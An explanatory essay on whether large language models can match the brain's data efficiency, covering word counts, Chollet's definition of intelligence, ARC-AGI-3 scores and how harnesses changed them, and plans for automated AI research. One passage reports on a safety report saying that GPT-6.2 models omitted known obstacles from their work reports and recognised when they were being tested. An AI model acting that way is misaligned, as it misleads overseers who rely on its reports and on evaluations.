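# Can scale and data match what brains learn with little data and energy?

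## What is compared when brains are set against large models

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. With enough training, it can hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. The human brain learns similar abilities, and some that the models still lack, from a childhood of talk and reading, while using about 20 watts of power. The models learn from tens of thousands of times more language, and training one occupies a data centre for weeks or months.

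Some researchers think large models' greater need for data and energy shows that current methods miss something basic about learning. Others think it stops mattering once the trained system works. Much of the debate is about data efficiency, or how much capability a learner gains per unit of data (often called sample efficiency). But the people arguing are often comparing different things.

### How a large model learns

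Language models are neural networks, which are large arrays of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. People often loosely compare a parameter to a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells whose strength changes as an animal learns. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an openly released model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any one step. The models process text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and averages roughly three quarters of an English word.

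Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the process for a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The network takes in about 8,000 tokens at a time and, at each position, assigns a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training program uses calculus to find the direction of change in each parameter that would have lowered the error, moves every parameter a tiny step that way, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. The team's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way. Nobody can afford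 many runs of that size, so developers plan them using scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data.

Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model by trial and reward, with the model's own attempts as the data. In the K2 Team's version, the model acts in a practice environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, an automatic checker scores the outcome, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The team did this separately for five fields, including tool use and scientific reasoning, and merged the five models into one. Finally, they fine-tuned the merged model by training it to imitate worked demonstrations.

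All of that changes the model's parameters, but in-context learning does not. The model picks up a task from examples or instructions in its input. For example, a user can explain the rules of an invented card game, and the model will often play it passably. It loses the skill once the explanation is no longer in its input.

People have no such sharp division between lasting training and temporary context. Someone who learns a game on Monday can usually still play it on Tuesday. For a machine to do the same, it would need continual learning, which means learning after deployment without destroying earlier learning. This is hard because of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when developers train a network on new ones. Brains may avoid this through offline consolidation, which strengthens and reorganises memories while no new input arrives, as in sleep. Consolidation includes replay,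 the reactivation of stored experience so that the learner can learn from it again. Engineers use replay too, and some also build world models, which are learned models of how an environment responds to actions, in which an agent can plan or practise.

### Counting the words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the usual form of the comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for sixteen hours a day has been awake for about 105,000 hours by the age of 18, and so has taken in 210 million words. Patel rounds this to 200 million and treats each word as one token. At three quarters of a word per token, the figure is closer to 280 million tokens.

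In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) used recordings of children's surroundings to estimate a range that includes Patel's number. His soft upper bound for the speech around a child is a million words a month, almost exactly what 2,000 an hour comes to. Reading two or three books a week as well could bring the total to 400 million words by age 20. Children who grow up with little talk around them may hear 100,000 words a month, and without much reading they would reach only about 30 million by the same age. Frank points out that a child with far less language than usual can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. The low figure is therefore a better guide to how much language a person needs than the higher ones, which are closer to what a person typically gets.

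On the machine side, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 33 trillion tokens of pretraining for the larger of its two models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports 29.2 trillion, and Xiaomi reports 27 trillion for its MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion, according to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, but that count mixes text with other media, so it is hard to compare with a count of words. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) warns that training sets can be compared directly only within one domain, such as language or vision.

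The table sets the three human estimates against the 15.1 trillion tokens of the largest K2-Horizon model and the 33 trillion of DeepSeek's.

| Language a person has met | In tokens | Ratio to 15.1 trillion | Ratio to 33 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million words (little talk, by age 20) | 40 million | 380,000 | 830,000 |
| 210 million words (2,000 an hour, by age 18) | 280 million | 54,000 | 120,000 |
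| 400 million words (keen reader, by age 20) | 530 million | 28,000 | 62,000 |

So the models were trained on roughly 30,000 to 800,000 times as much language as a person receives, with 100,000 as a reasonable middle figure. Patel puts the ratio at "close to a million fold", which for his typical person would require a corpus of nearly 200 trillion tokens. He says frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens but gives no source, and none of the published figures above comes near the top of that range. As Frank noted, many companies keep their totals secret, so the larger ratio may be right for some of their models.

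In 2023, Frank estimated that large language models were trained on four or five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more language data than children receive, and at least three more than the most literate adults receive. He was comparing people with GPT-3, trained on about 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, trained on about a trillion. Training sets have since grown by a factor of fifteen or more, so the gap is now more than four orders of magnitude even for the most literate adults.

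All of these figures are rough, partly because a token is not a fixed unit. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model, gives a training volume of 12.5 trillion tokens but adds that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under other developers' methods of splitting text. The K2 Team's corpus includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which are text generated by software, and it is not clear how to compare those with what a parent says to a child. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) treats any such comparison as accurate only to an order of magnitude, because web text is not speech addressed to a child and because people also learn through their senses. Still, an error of 20 per cent, or even a factor of three, matters little when the ratio is 100,000.

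### Four questions that debates run together

The word count bears on how much data a model's first training took. That is only one of the four questions that arguments about brains and models slide between:

- whether a machine reaches a given capability at all, at whatever price;
- how much data its first, general training took;
- how much data each further skill takes after that;
- how much energy the learning uses.

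A system can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. A model that writes good software has that capability even if it needed most of the world's published code to learn it, and a model trained on little data isn't necessarily good. Developers pay for a model's initial training only once, however many copies they run.

The data that brains and networks need for their first training is hard to compare because evolution has already shaped a newborn brain, whereas a network's parameters start with no knowledge. A learner's prior is what it knows or assumes before it meets the data in question, and the human prior is hard to quantify. Comparing how the two learn further skills is somewhat fairer, since by then both have a background. Patel argues most forcefully about these later skills. He writes that an educated person does not need 100 different professors to learn a new programming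 language, but even a pretrained model does. He estimates that each skill takes the work of at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes, and he points to job listings from the firms that supply these experts. The listings are suggestive evidence at best, because they show what AI companies are buying, which may be far more than they need.

The K2 Team's paper reports that the final round of fine-tuning for its largest model used 330 billion tokens, on top of those used in pretraining. That is over a thousand times the language a person encounters in 18 years. The round covered many skills together, so the figure doesn't show how much data each skill needed, but it makes it hard to believe that only pretraining takes a lot of data.

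Whether trained models are data-efficient depends on whether in-context learning counts as learning a skill. DeepSeek's models accept a million tokens of input at once, about 750,000 words, or what a person hears and reads in a little over three weeks. Within that input, a model may need only a handful of examples to do something new, which is quite efficient if this counts as learning. If learning has to last, the relevant measure is what fine-tuning requires.

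Energy use depends more on computation than on data. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training run listed among the key findings of Epoch AI, a research institute, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. A developer can use more computation on the same text by enlarging the model or by training on the text several times. This takes more energy but may improve data efficiency, so a machine could in principle close the data gap with brains while widening the energy gap.

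### Intelligence as skill, or as the gaining of it

Which of these questions matters most depends partly on how one defines intelligence. Earlier AI researchers tended to define it by performance. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Under that definition, the amount of training data is an engineering detail that doesn't affect whether a machine counts as intelligent.

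Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that this gets the matter wrong. His example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have acquired the skill through a general ability to learn, and we rightly take the skill as a sign of that ability. A chess program licenses no such inference, because its programmers may have put the skill there by hand or through an enormous number of practice games. With unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge, Chollet wrote, developers can "buy" any level of skill they like. He therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. Without its weights and its averaging over possible courses of training, his formula has this shape:

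intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the full solution that a learner could not get from the best solution to its practice cases. Chollet measures such quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would do the job, a method from algorithmic information theory.

Data is central to the formula, both for the first training and for each skill learned afterwards. If two learners with equal priors reach the same skill on the same task, the one that needed 100,000 times as much experience scores far lower. The formula leaves out energy, which Chollet discusses separately as another kind of efficiency that could be added. Priors are in the denominator with experience, so any knowledge that evolution built into the brain lowers the human score. If evolution built in a lot,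 people are less remarkable learners than the word count suggests. A ratio like this can only show a difference of degree, although Saldaña Ulloa reads Chollet's definition as making the data gap a difference in kind. The size of the difference depends on the brain's priors, which nobody has measured.

Chollet's definition has its critics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on rival definitions of human-level AI, argues that definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's, which in practice is tied to his ARC test, can be so narrow that it measures a knack for that test's abstract puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skill is one manifestation of intelligence but argues that the everyday notion is too broad to reduce to it. Chollet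 did not claim to have found the one true definition, and he accepted that performance is the right measure when people only want the task done. An employer who needs contracts checked, for example, can reasonably ignore how the checker learned. But when a system faces work that nobody prepared it for, its past performance is a weaker guide, and how efficiently it can learn something new starts to matter.

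There are three competing views of the gap in learning efficiency between brains and large models. The first is that models can reach human capabilities with enough data and computation, however inefficiently they learn. The second is that brains use a better learning method, and that giving current methods more data and computation won't produce it. The third is that prior knowledge, size and training choices explain most of the gap, and that no undiscovered principle of learning is needed to explain it.

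## The view that scale can succeed without the brain's efficiency

People who expect scale to succeed rarely deny that models need far more data than brains. They argue that AI companies can afford the extra training because computation keeps getting cheaper and companies can use a trained model any number of times.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His main reason was that the price of computation falls exponentially. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, and with fixed computation the obvious way to improve a program is to write human knowledge into it. But within a little more than the length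 of a research project, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake those that depend on built-in knowledge.

Chess was one of his examples. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, yet the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning from large datasets replaced rules written by experts.

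If the pattern holds, AI developers don't need to copy the brain's way of learning. Sutton's argument concerns computation, though, and a shortage of data is a different problem. A chess program can generate its own practice games, while a language model starts from text that people wrote, of which there is a limited supply. Sutton, the author whom supporters of large language models quote most, doesn't regard those models as a clear success for his argument. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he accepted that they use massive computation but said that they also put in a great deal of human knowledge, which his essay warned against relying on. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

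*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presented the debate as a dialogue between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, who disagreed mainly about the supply of text. The sceptic estimated that training a model to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 FLOP, which would require 100,000 times more data than developers seemed to have. The believer answered that models could make their own training data, because once a model succeeds at a task 1 per cent of the time, developers can reward those successes until it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, then move on to longer tasks. The sceptic replied that nobody had shown that such training added abilities rather than bringing out ones the model already had. Patel himself gave 70 per cent odds that scaling, along with better algorithms and hardware, would produce human-level AI by 2040.

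The sceptic's estimate now looks much too high. The sceptic thought the necessary computation was about 200 million times what xAI used to train Grok 4. Yet OpenAI writes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades. This is the company's own account, and a proof isn't the same as a scientific paper. But even if OpenAI used a hundred times as much computation as xAI did, the sceptic's estimate would still be two million times what OpenAI used.

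However, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that models with only pretraining still do poorly on Chollet's original 2019 puzzles, even with bigger models and more text. Scores rose only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Supporters of scale can fairly describe long reasoning as another general method of using computation, the kind Sutton recommended, though critics can fairly reply that it was a new idea and that progress would have stalled without it.

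### Pooling what copies learn, and spreading what training costs

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital systems have a large advantage over brains in sharing what they learn. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a network at once, each on different data. Each copy works out how its parameters should change. The copies then exchange these changes and all apply the average, so they remain identical and every copy gains from what the others saw. Brains can't do this, because no two have the same wiring and one brain's synapse strengths would not work in another. People have to share knowledge through sentences, which Hinton puts at about a hundred bits each, whereas copies of a large network exchange billions or trillions of numbers.

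Developers already train large models this way. If 10,000 copies divide up the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train the largest K2-Horizon model, each reads about 1.5 billion, or roughly five times what a typical person has heard and read by age 18. The result is one model that has learned from all 10,000 shares. Pooling shortens training but doesn't reduce the total amount of data needed, so it helps most where data is plentiful and does little for a skill with only a few hundred examples in the world. Copies also don't pool what they learn from users in conversation unless the developer collects the records and trains on them.

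Even without pooling, Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money. He imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would be near retirement by the end and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can take in that much data quickly, and its developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions.

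Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose an accountant costs $200,000 to train and completes 40,000 pieces of work over a career, so the training costs $5 per piece. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, 5,000 times as much, but handles 10 billion requests before its developer replaces it, so its training costs 10 cents per request. A more efficient method that cut the model's training cost by 90% would save 9 cents per request. That saving would be worthwhile, but even without it, the model's training cost per request is one-fiftieth of the accountant's per piece of work.

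The training cost per answer falls as a model is used more, but the developer still pays for the computation behind every answer. A model can also be in use for only a short time. ARC Prize's *Results*, the foundation's running table of scores, lists GPT-6 on 2 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. A new version may reuse much of an older one's training, but if it doesn't, those billions of requests have to come within a few months.

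### A test of learning unfamiliar games

A model must be able to do a piece of work before it can repeat it cheaply, and a lot of work includes something new. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system handles novelty. It has 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning.

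The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go". The games rely only on ideas that the designers think people share from early in life, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. This is an attempt to equalize the priors of people and machines. Priors are one of the two terms in the denominator of Chollet's formula for intelligence.

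The scoring concentrates on the other half, experience. For each level of a game that the system completes:

level score = (actions a person needed ÷ actions the system needed)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions used by members of the public who finished the level when playing the game for the first time. If that figure is 10, a system that also needs 10 actions scores 100 per cent, one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. A system that beats the human figure earns a small, capped bonus, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the fifth is worth five times the first. So in a game of five levels, a system that matches the human figure on the first three and never finishes the fourth scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

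The designers squared the ratio to penalize blind trial and error. In a 2025 trial competition on an early version, the two best entries relied largely on trying as many actions as possible to find a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58 per cent.

The score does not count reasoning between moves, so a system can compute for an hour before a single key press without losing a point. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a system needs, which is a form of data efficiency, but not how much computation the system uses to make the most of that experience.

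The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but few individuals could solve all of them. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished. The comparison also ranks only the people who completed a level, leaving out those who gave up. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

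When the benchmark came out in March 2026, none of the most capable AI models of the time reached 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision of the foundation's paper puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50 per cent. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Date (2026) | Model | Software connecting it to the games | Score |
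|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's minimal setup | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100% |

### Why the same model scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

A harness is the software that passes each screen of the game to the model and passes the model's reply back. It also determines what the model can remember. After every move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol had used to work out what was going on, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes. Once that record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's researchers found in July that the model did much better when they changed two settings, so that it kept its reasoning and summarised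 old material instead of losing it. With the same parameters, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a uniform setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons between models fair. By September it was publishing results from both kinds of setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, compared with 35.2 per cent on the Standard harness at the same setting.

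Many news reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that the proper comparison is 62.7 with 7.8. Measured this way, the score still rose eightfold from one model to the next in about two months.

The higher figure is the better comparison with people, because human testers could remember their earlier thinking, and a setup that preserves the model's reasoning is closer to those conditions. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it in about as few actions as a person does. ARC Prize had expected machines to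 need much more exploration than people even once they could finish the games.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. It reduced each game to a compact shorthand it had devised, recording where objects were, what rules seemed to govern them and which moves it planned. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, which way the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. In effect, Astra wrote a small world model and used it to plan.

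Astra's result is the strongest evidence so far that scale can succeed. Astra presumably needed as much data for its initial training as other large models do, but afterwards it could learn a new game from less experience than a typical successful human player needs. Initial training on large amounts of data may therefore produce an efficient learner, at least within a single context.

Astra's efficiency in actions was expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 over 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. The games are also small, with rules that never changed and a definite end to every level, and a typical human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it declined to call Astra human-level AI.

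Two papers disagree about what held the earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception, not planning. A person sees shapes on a screen, whereas the model receives a grid of numbers and has to recover the shapes from it. If that is right, the low scores in March were weaker evidence about learning than many people assumed. The foundation's paper takes the opposite position. With a harness built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, so it could evidently read that screen. On another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation took this as a sign that the harness helped through strategies its human designers had built in.

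### Whether the training data already covered the tasks

Critics of the scale view suspect that scores like these come from training on similar tasks. A model that has practised on a million puzzles of one type may be able to solve another without being unusually good at learning.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not the developers intended it. According to its paper, a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles like the published ones and solve them, check the answers automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat until the practice set covers almost anything the test could contain. As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents its coloured grids as numbers, and the testers' prompt included neither the test's name nor the colour each number stood for. The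 model's reasoning still used the correct colours, which suggests that its training data contained plenty of ARC puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3's designers made this harder by giving the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, and outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data to see whether it did. The other scores don't settle the question. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5 per cent on the first ARC test and 81.7 on the second but only 2.55 on the third. If its success on the puzzles came from a general ability to work out new rules, more of it should have carried over, although the games also demand exploration and a long memory. But GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games with no extra training, so it already had much of the ability. By late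 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72. We would expect such scores if the three companies had independently built better learners, but also if all three had trained on similar games.

Paid work involves less guesswork, because AI companies openly buy training data for particular tasks. Patel points to job listings from firms such as Mercor and Surge, which have sought people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, and consultants to write template market research. He says the industry earns billions of dollars a year but gives no source.

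Companies want so much of this material partly because of how reinforcement learning works. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the training program reinforces only those that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds one time in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. If it succeeds one time in a million, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Worked examples from experts raise the success rate enough for the model to learn by trial and error.

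Patel estimates that a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Most of this extra practice takes computation rather than human labour, since the model produces the attempts itself. Experts still have to contribute their share in each field.

Patel also thinks that data explains why openly released models trail the best private ones by only about four months, a figure he takes from Epoch AI. He argues that rivals can train on a leading model's answers but can't as easily copy its developer's private engineering methods. If those methods were driving progress, rivals would take longer to catch up. This is plausible but weak evidence, because published research, staff who change employers and cheaper computation would also help rivals catch up.

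Supporters of scale can accept most of this and still think the approach will be worth the money, because so much work consists of common tasks. Suppose it costs $1 million to teach a model one skill with expert examples and practice tasks. If customers use that skill ten million times, the cost is 10 cents per use. If they use it a thousand times, the cost is $1,000 per use, and hiring a person probably makes more sense. Patel accepts that covering the common tasks is enormously valuable. But he thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve problems every day that are far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

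According to the ARC Prize Foundation, current reasoning models can automate a field only if their training has covered the relevant knowledge and there is an exact way to check answers. Software tests provide such a check, but it may take years to learn whether a merger was a good idea. The foundation argues that human reasoning isn't tied to prior knowledge of a field in this way.

How much this matters depends on how much models can learn in context. If a model can learn a firm's unusual procedures from its manuals and a few corrections, as Astra learned unfamiliar games, developers don't have to train it on every rare task and need only give it enough practice at learning. The ARC-AGI-3 results make this more plausible than it was at the start of 2026. But they come from puzzles that take people a few minutes, and a new employee may need months to learn a job in which no one has written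 down the rules or defined success.

### Leaving the problem to automated researchers

Patel says the AI companies have a different plan for work that they can't cover in advance. They intend to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. This plan doesn't require current methods to match the brain, only to produce researchers good enough to find a better method.

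Spreading costs works especially well for better learning methods, because each has to be discovered only once and every later model can use it. A company could therefore afford to spend a great deal on the search. Data efficiency is also fairly easy to measure. A researcher can train a model on a small, fixed body of text and measure its error on text it wasn't trained on. An automated researcher could try thousands of variations and get a clear score for each, which is the kind of feedback reinforcement learning needs.

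A learning method that works in small models may fail in large ones. Testing it at full size can occupy a data centre for weeks, and a thousand automated researchers would have to share the same computers. The reasoning may also be circular. If models do well only where their training has prepared them, they should do worst at inventing a fundamentally new learning method. The ARC Prize Foundation wrote in the spring of 2026 that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. OpenAI's mathematical results are evidence against so firm a claim, since nobody could have trained a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. But mathematics is a favourable case, because other mathematicians or a proof-checking program can establish whether a proof is correct.

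In its November 2026 safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to the public that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't meet it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework defined that threshold as help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Such help would speed up the search for better methods, but it wouldn't replace human researchers.

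The classification is also OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and other findings in the same report make it harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide to its behaviour in use. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That would be a serious fault in an automated researcher, because anyone relying on its reports could easily believe in a false efficiency gain unless they repeated the experiments.

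AI has already made modest improvements to the way AI is trained. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, had sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini and cut total training time by 1 per cent. This saved computation but not data. A training method designed mainly by AI systems would be convincing evidence for the companies' plan if it reached the same skill with a tenth of the data or less and independent researchers reproduced the result in both small and large models. Even a tenfold saving would close only a small part of the 100,000-fold gap.

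## The view that brains learn by a better method

The human brain proves that learning from far less data is possible. People who hold the second view conclude that the brain uses a method AI researchers haven't found.

The difference in word count alone can't establish that brains learn by a better method. A newborn's brain isn't blank, and children see and touch things as well as hearing about them, so a model may need more words only because it lacks these advantages. Better evidence comes from comparing how a person and a machine learn something new when both already have general knowledge.

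### What a new skill costs an educated learner

Patel makes this case in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Much like Chollet, he measures intelligence by how much data a learner needs to work competently in a field. By that standard, he isn't sure AI has made much progress in several years. Models can do far more than before, but he thinks this is mainly because companies have gathered more and better training data.

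He counts reinforcement learning as part of the same trend. In his view, it uses computation to produce good examples, and the model then learns from them much as it learns from web text. On this account, recent gains came from more examples, while the amount a model learns from each one has hardly changed.

The usual reply is that evolution did the brain's pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the result, at 3 gigabytes compared with terabytes for a frontier model's parameters. His figure is too high, if anything, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up nearly 4,000 times as much. Patel thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings for learning, along with innate goals to steer it, and that the brain still does its equivalent of parameter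 training within one lifetime. But some inherited knowledge, such as that objects go on existing when out of sight, takes few bits to store and could save a lot of data.

In his other answer, Patel supposes that evolution does account for the trillions of tokens in pretraining. A pretrained model would then have caught up, and should learn about as quickly as an educated adult. Patel argues that it doesn't, and his example of the programming language and the hundred professors is meant to show this. He also asks readers to imagine needing a couple of decades of courses, with hundreds of professors teaching at once and millions of practice tasks, to learn to polish a Word file. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for that task specifically, so if the difference is real, it must come from something other than evolution.

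This is the strongest part of Patel's essay, but it assumes that the adult and the AI model start the new skill equally well prepared, which may not be true. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of building a financial model in Excel. If the training data contain only finished spreadsheets, they leave out the steps for making them, and experts have to record those steps separately. An office worker has probably watched a colleague build one. Some of what AI companies buy may therefore be experience that is missing from the web and that any learner would need.

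A programming language may also be a poor example for Patel's argument. A 300-page manual has perhaps 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, which fits easily into the million tokens that DeepSeek's models accept. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after processing its documentation once, without help from professors. But it won't get better at using the tool over the following months, as a programmer would, unless its developer trains it again. Patel's argument is stronger for skills that take long practice or that nobody has written down.

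Experiments on how far models' abilities extend beyond their training give mixed results. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews several and concludes that models mostly learn and generalise less efficiently than people in reasoning tasks. In one, Duchnowski and colleagues reworded three standard optimisation problems, including finding the shortest route through a set of points, so that they no longer resembled the textbook versions. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell quickly as the problems grew to include more items, and a simple rule of taking the best-looking next step often did as well. However, the researchers didn't test any people, and both models date from 2024.

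Another experiment in Lappin's review suggests the opposite. Andrew Lampinen showed a model two examples, then tested whether it could judge if verbs agreed with their subjects in convoluted sentences. Even a small version of the model did at least as well as people in earlier experiments, who had received more instruction. But the model had already processed an enormous amount of English. Because efficiency at a new task can depend so much on earlier training, it is hard to tell from a single task whether one learning method is better than another.

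### Three researchers who see a fundamental gap

Several of the field's best-known researchers have reached conclusions like Patel's. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, put the gap between people and models at about a thousandfold, which is one hundredth of the middle figure from counting words.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long compared machines with teenagers, who he says can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. In a 2022 position paper, he argued that teenagers learn so quickly because they already know a great deal about how the world works, mostly from observation. He thinks machines need to learn world models in a similar way, largely from video, and that language models trained on text won't reach human-level intelligence. But he thinks researchers don't yet know how to build a machine that would learn as much as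 a teenager does from the same years of experience.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do, and that this was a fundamental problem. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, and he thought current models resembled the first, only with even more practice.

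Sutskever also argued from evolution. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may well inherit a head start at both. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people learn those efficiently too. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. The inference is reasonable, though a recent skill can draw on much older ones. Reading a graph, for example, uses an ability to judge lengths and slopes that is much older than graphs.

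### Learning to drive

Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads. Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion while supervising the company's self-driving software. The table converts these distances to hours at an assumed average of 30 miles an hour and compares them with a teenager's 20 hours of practice and the roughly 93,000 hours a 16-year-old has been awake.

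| Fleet | Road miles | Hours at 30 mph | Ratio to 20 hours of practice | Ratio to 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 200 million | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 70 |
| Tesla | 10 billion | 330 million | 17 million | 3,600 |

Patel says that even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. On road miles alone, this fits Tesla but not Waymo. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its ratio. But both fleets kept adding miles long after their software could drive, so the totals overstate how much experience the software needed to learn.

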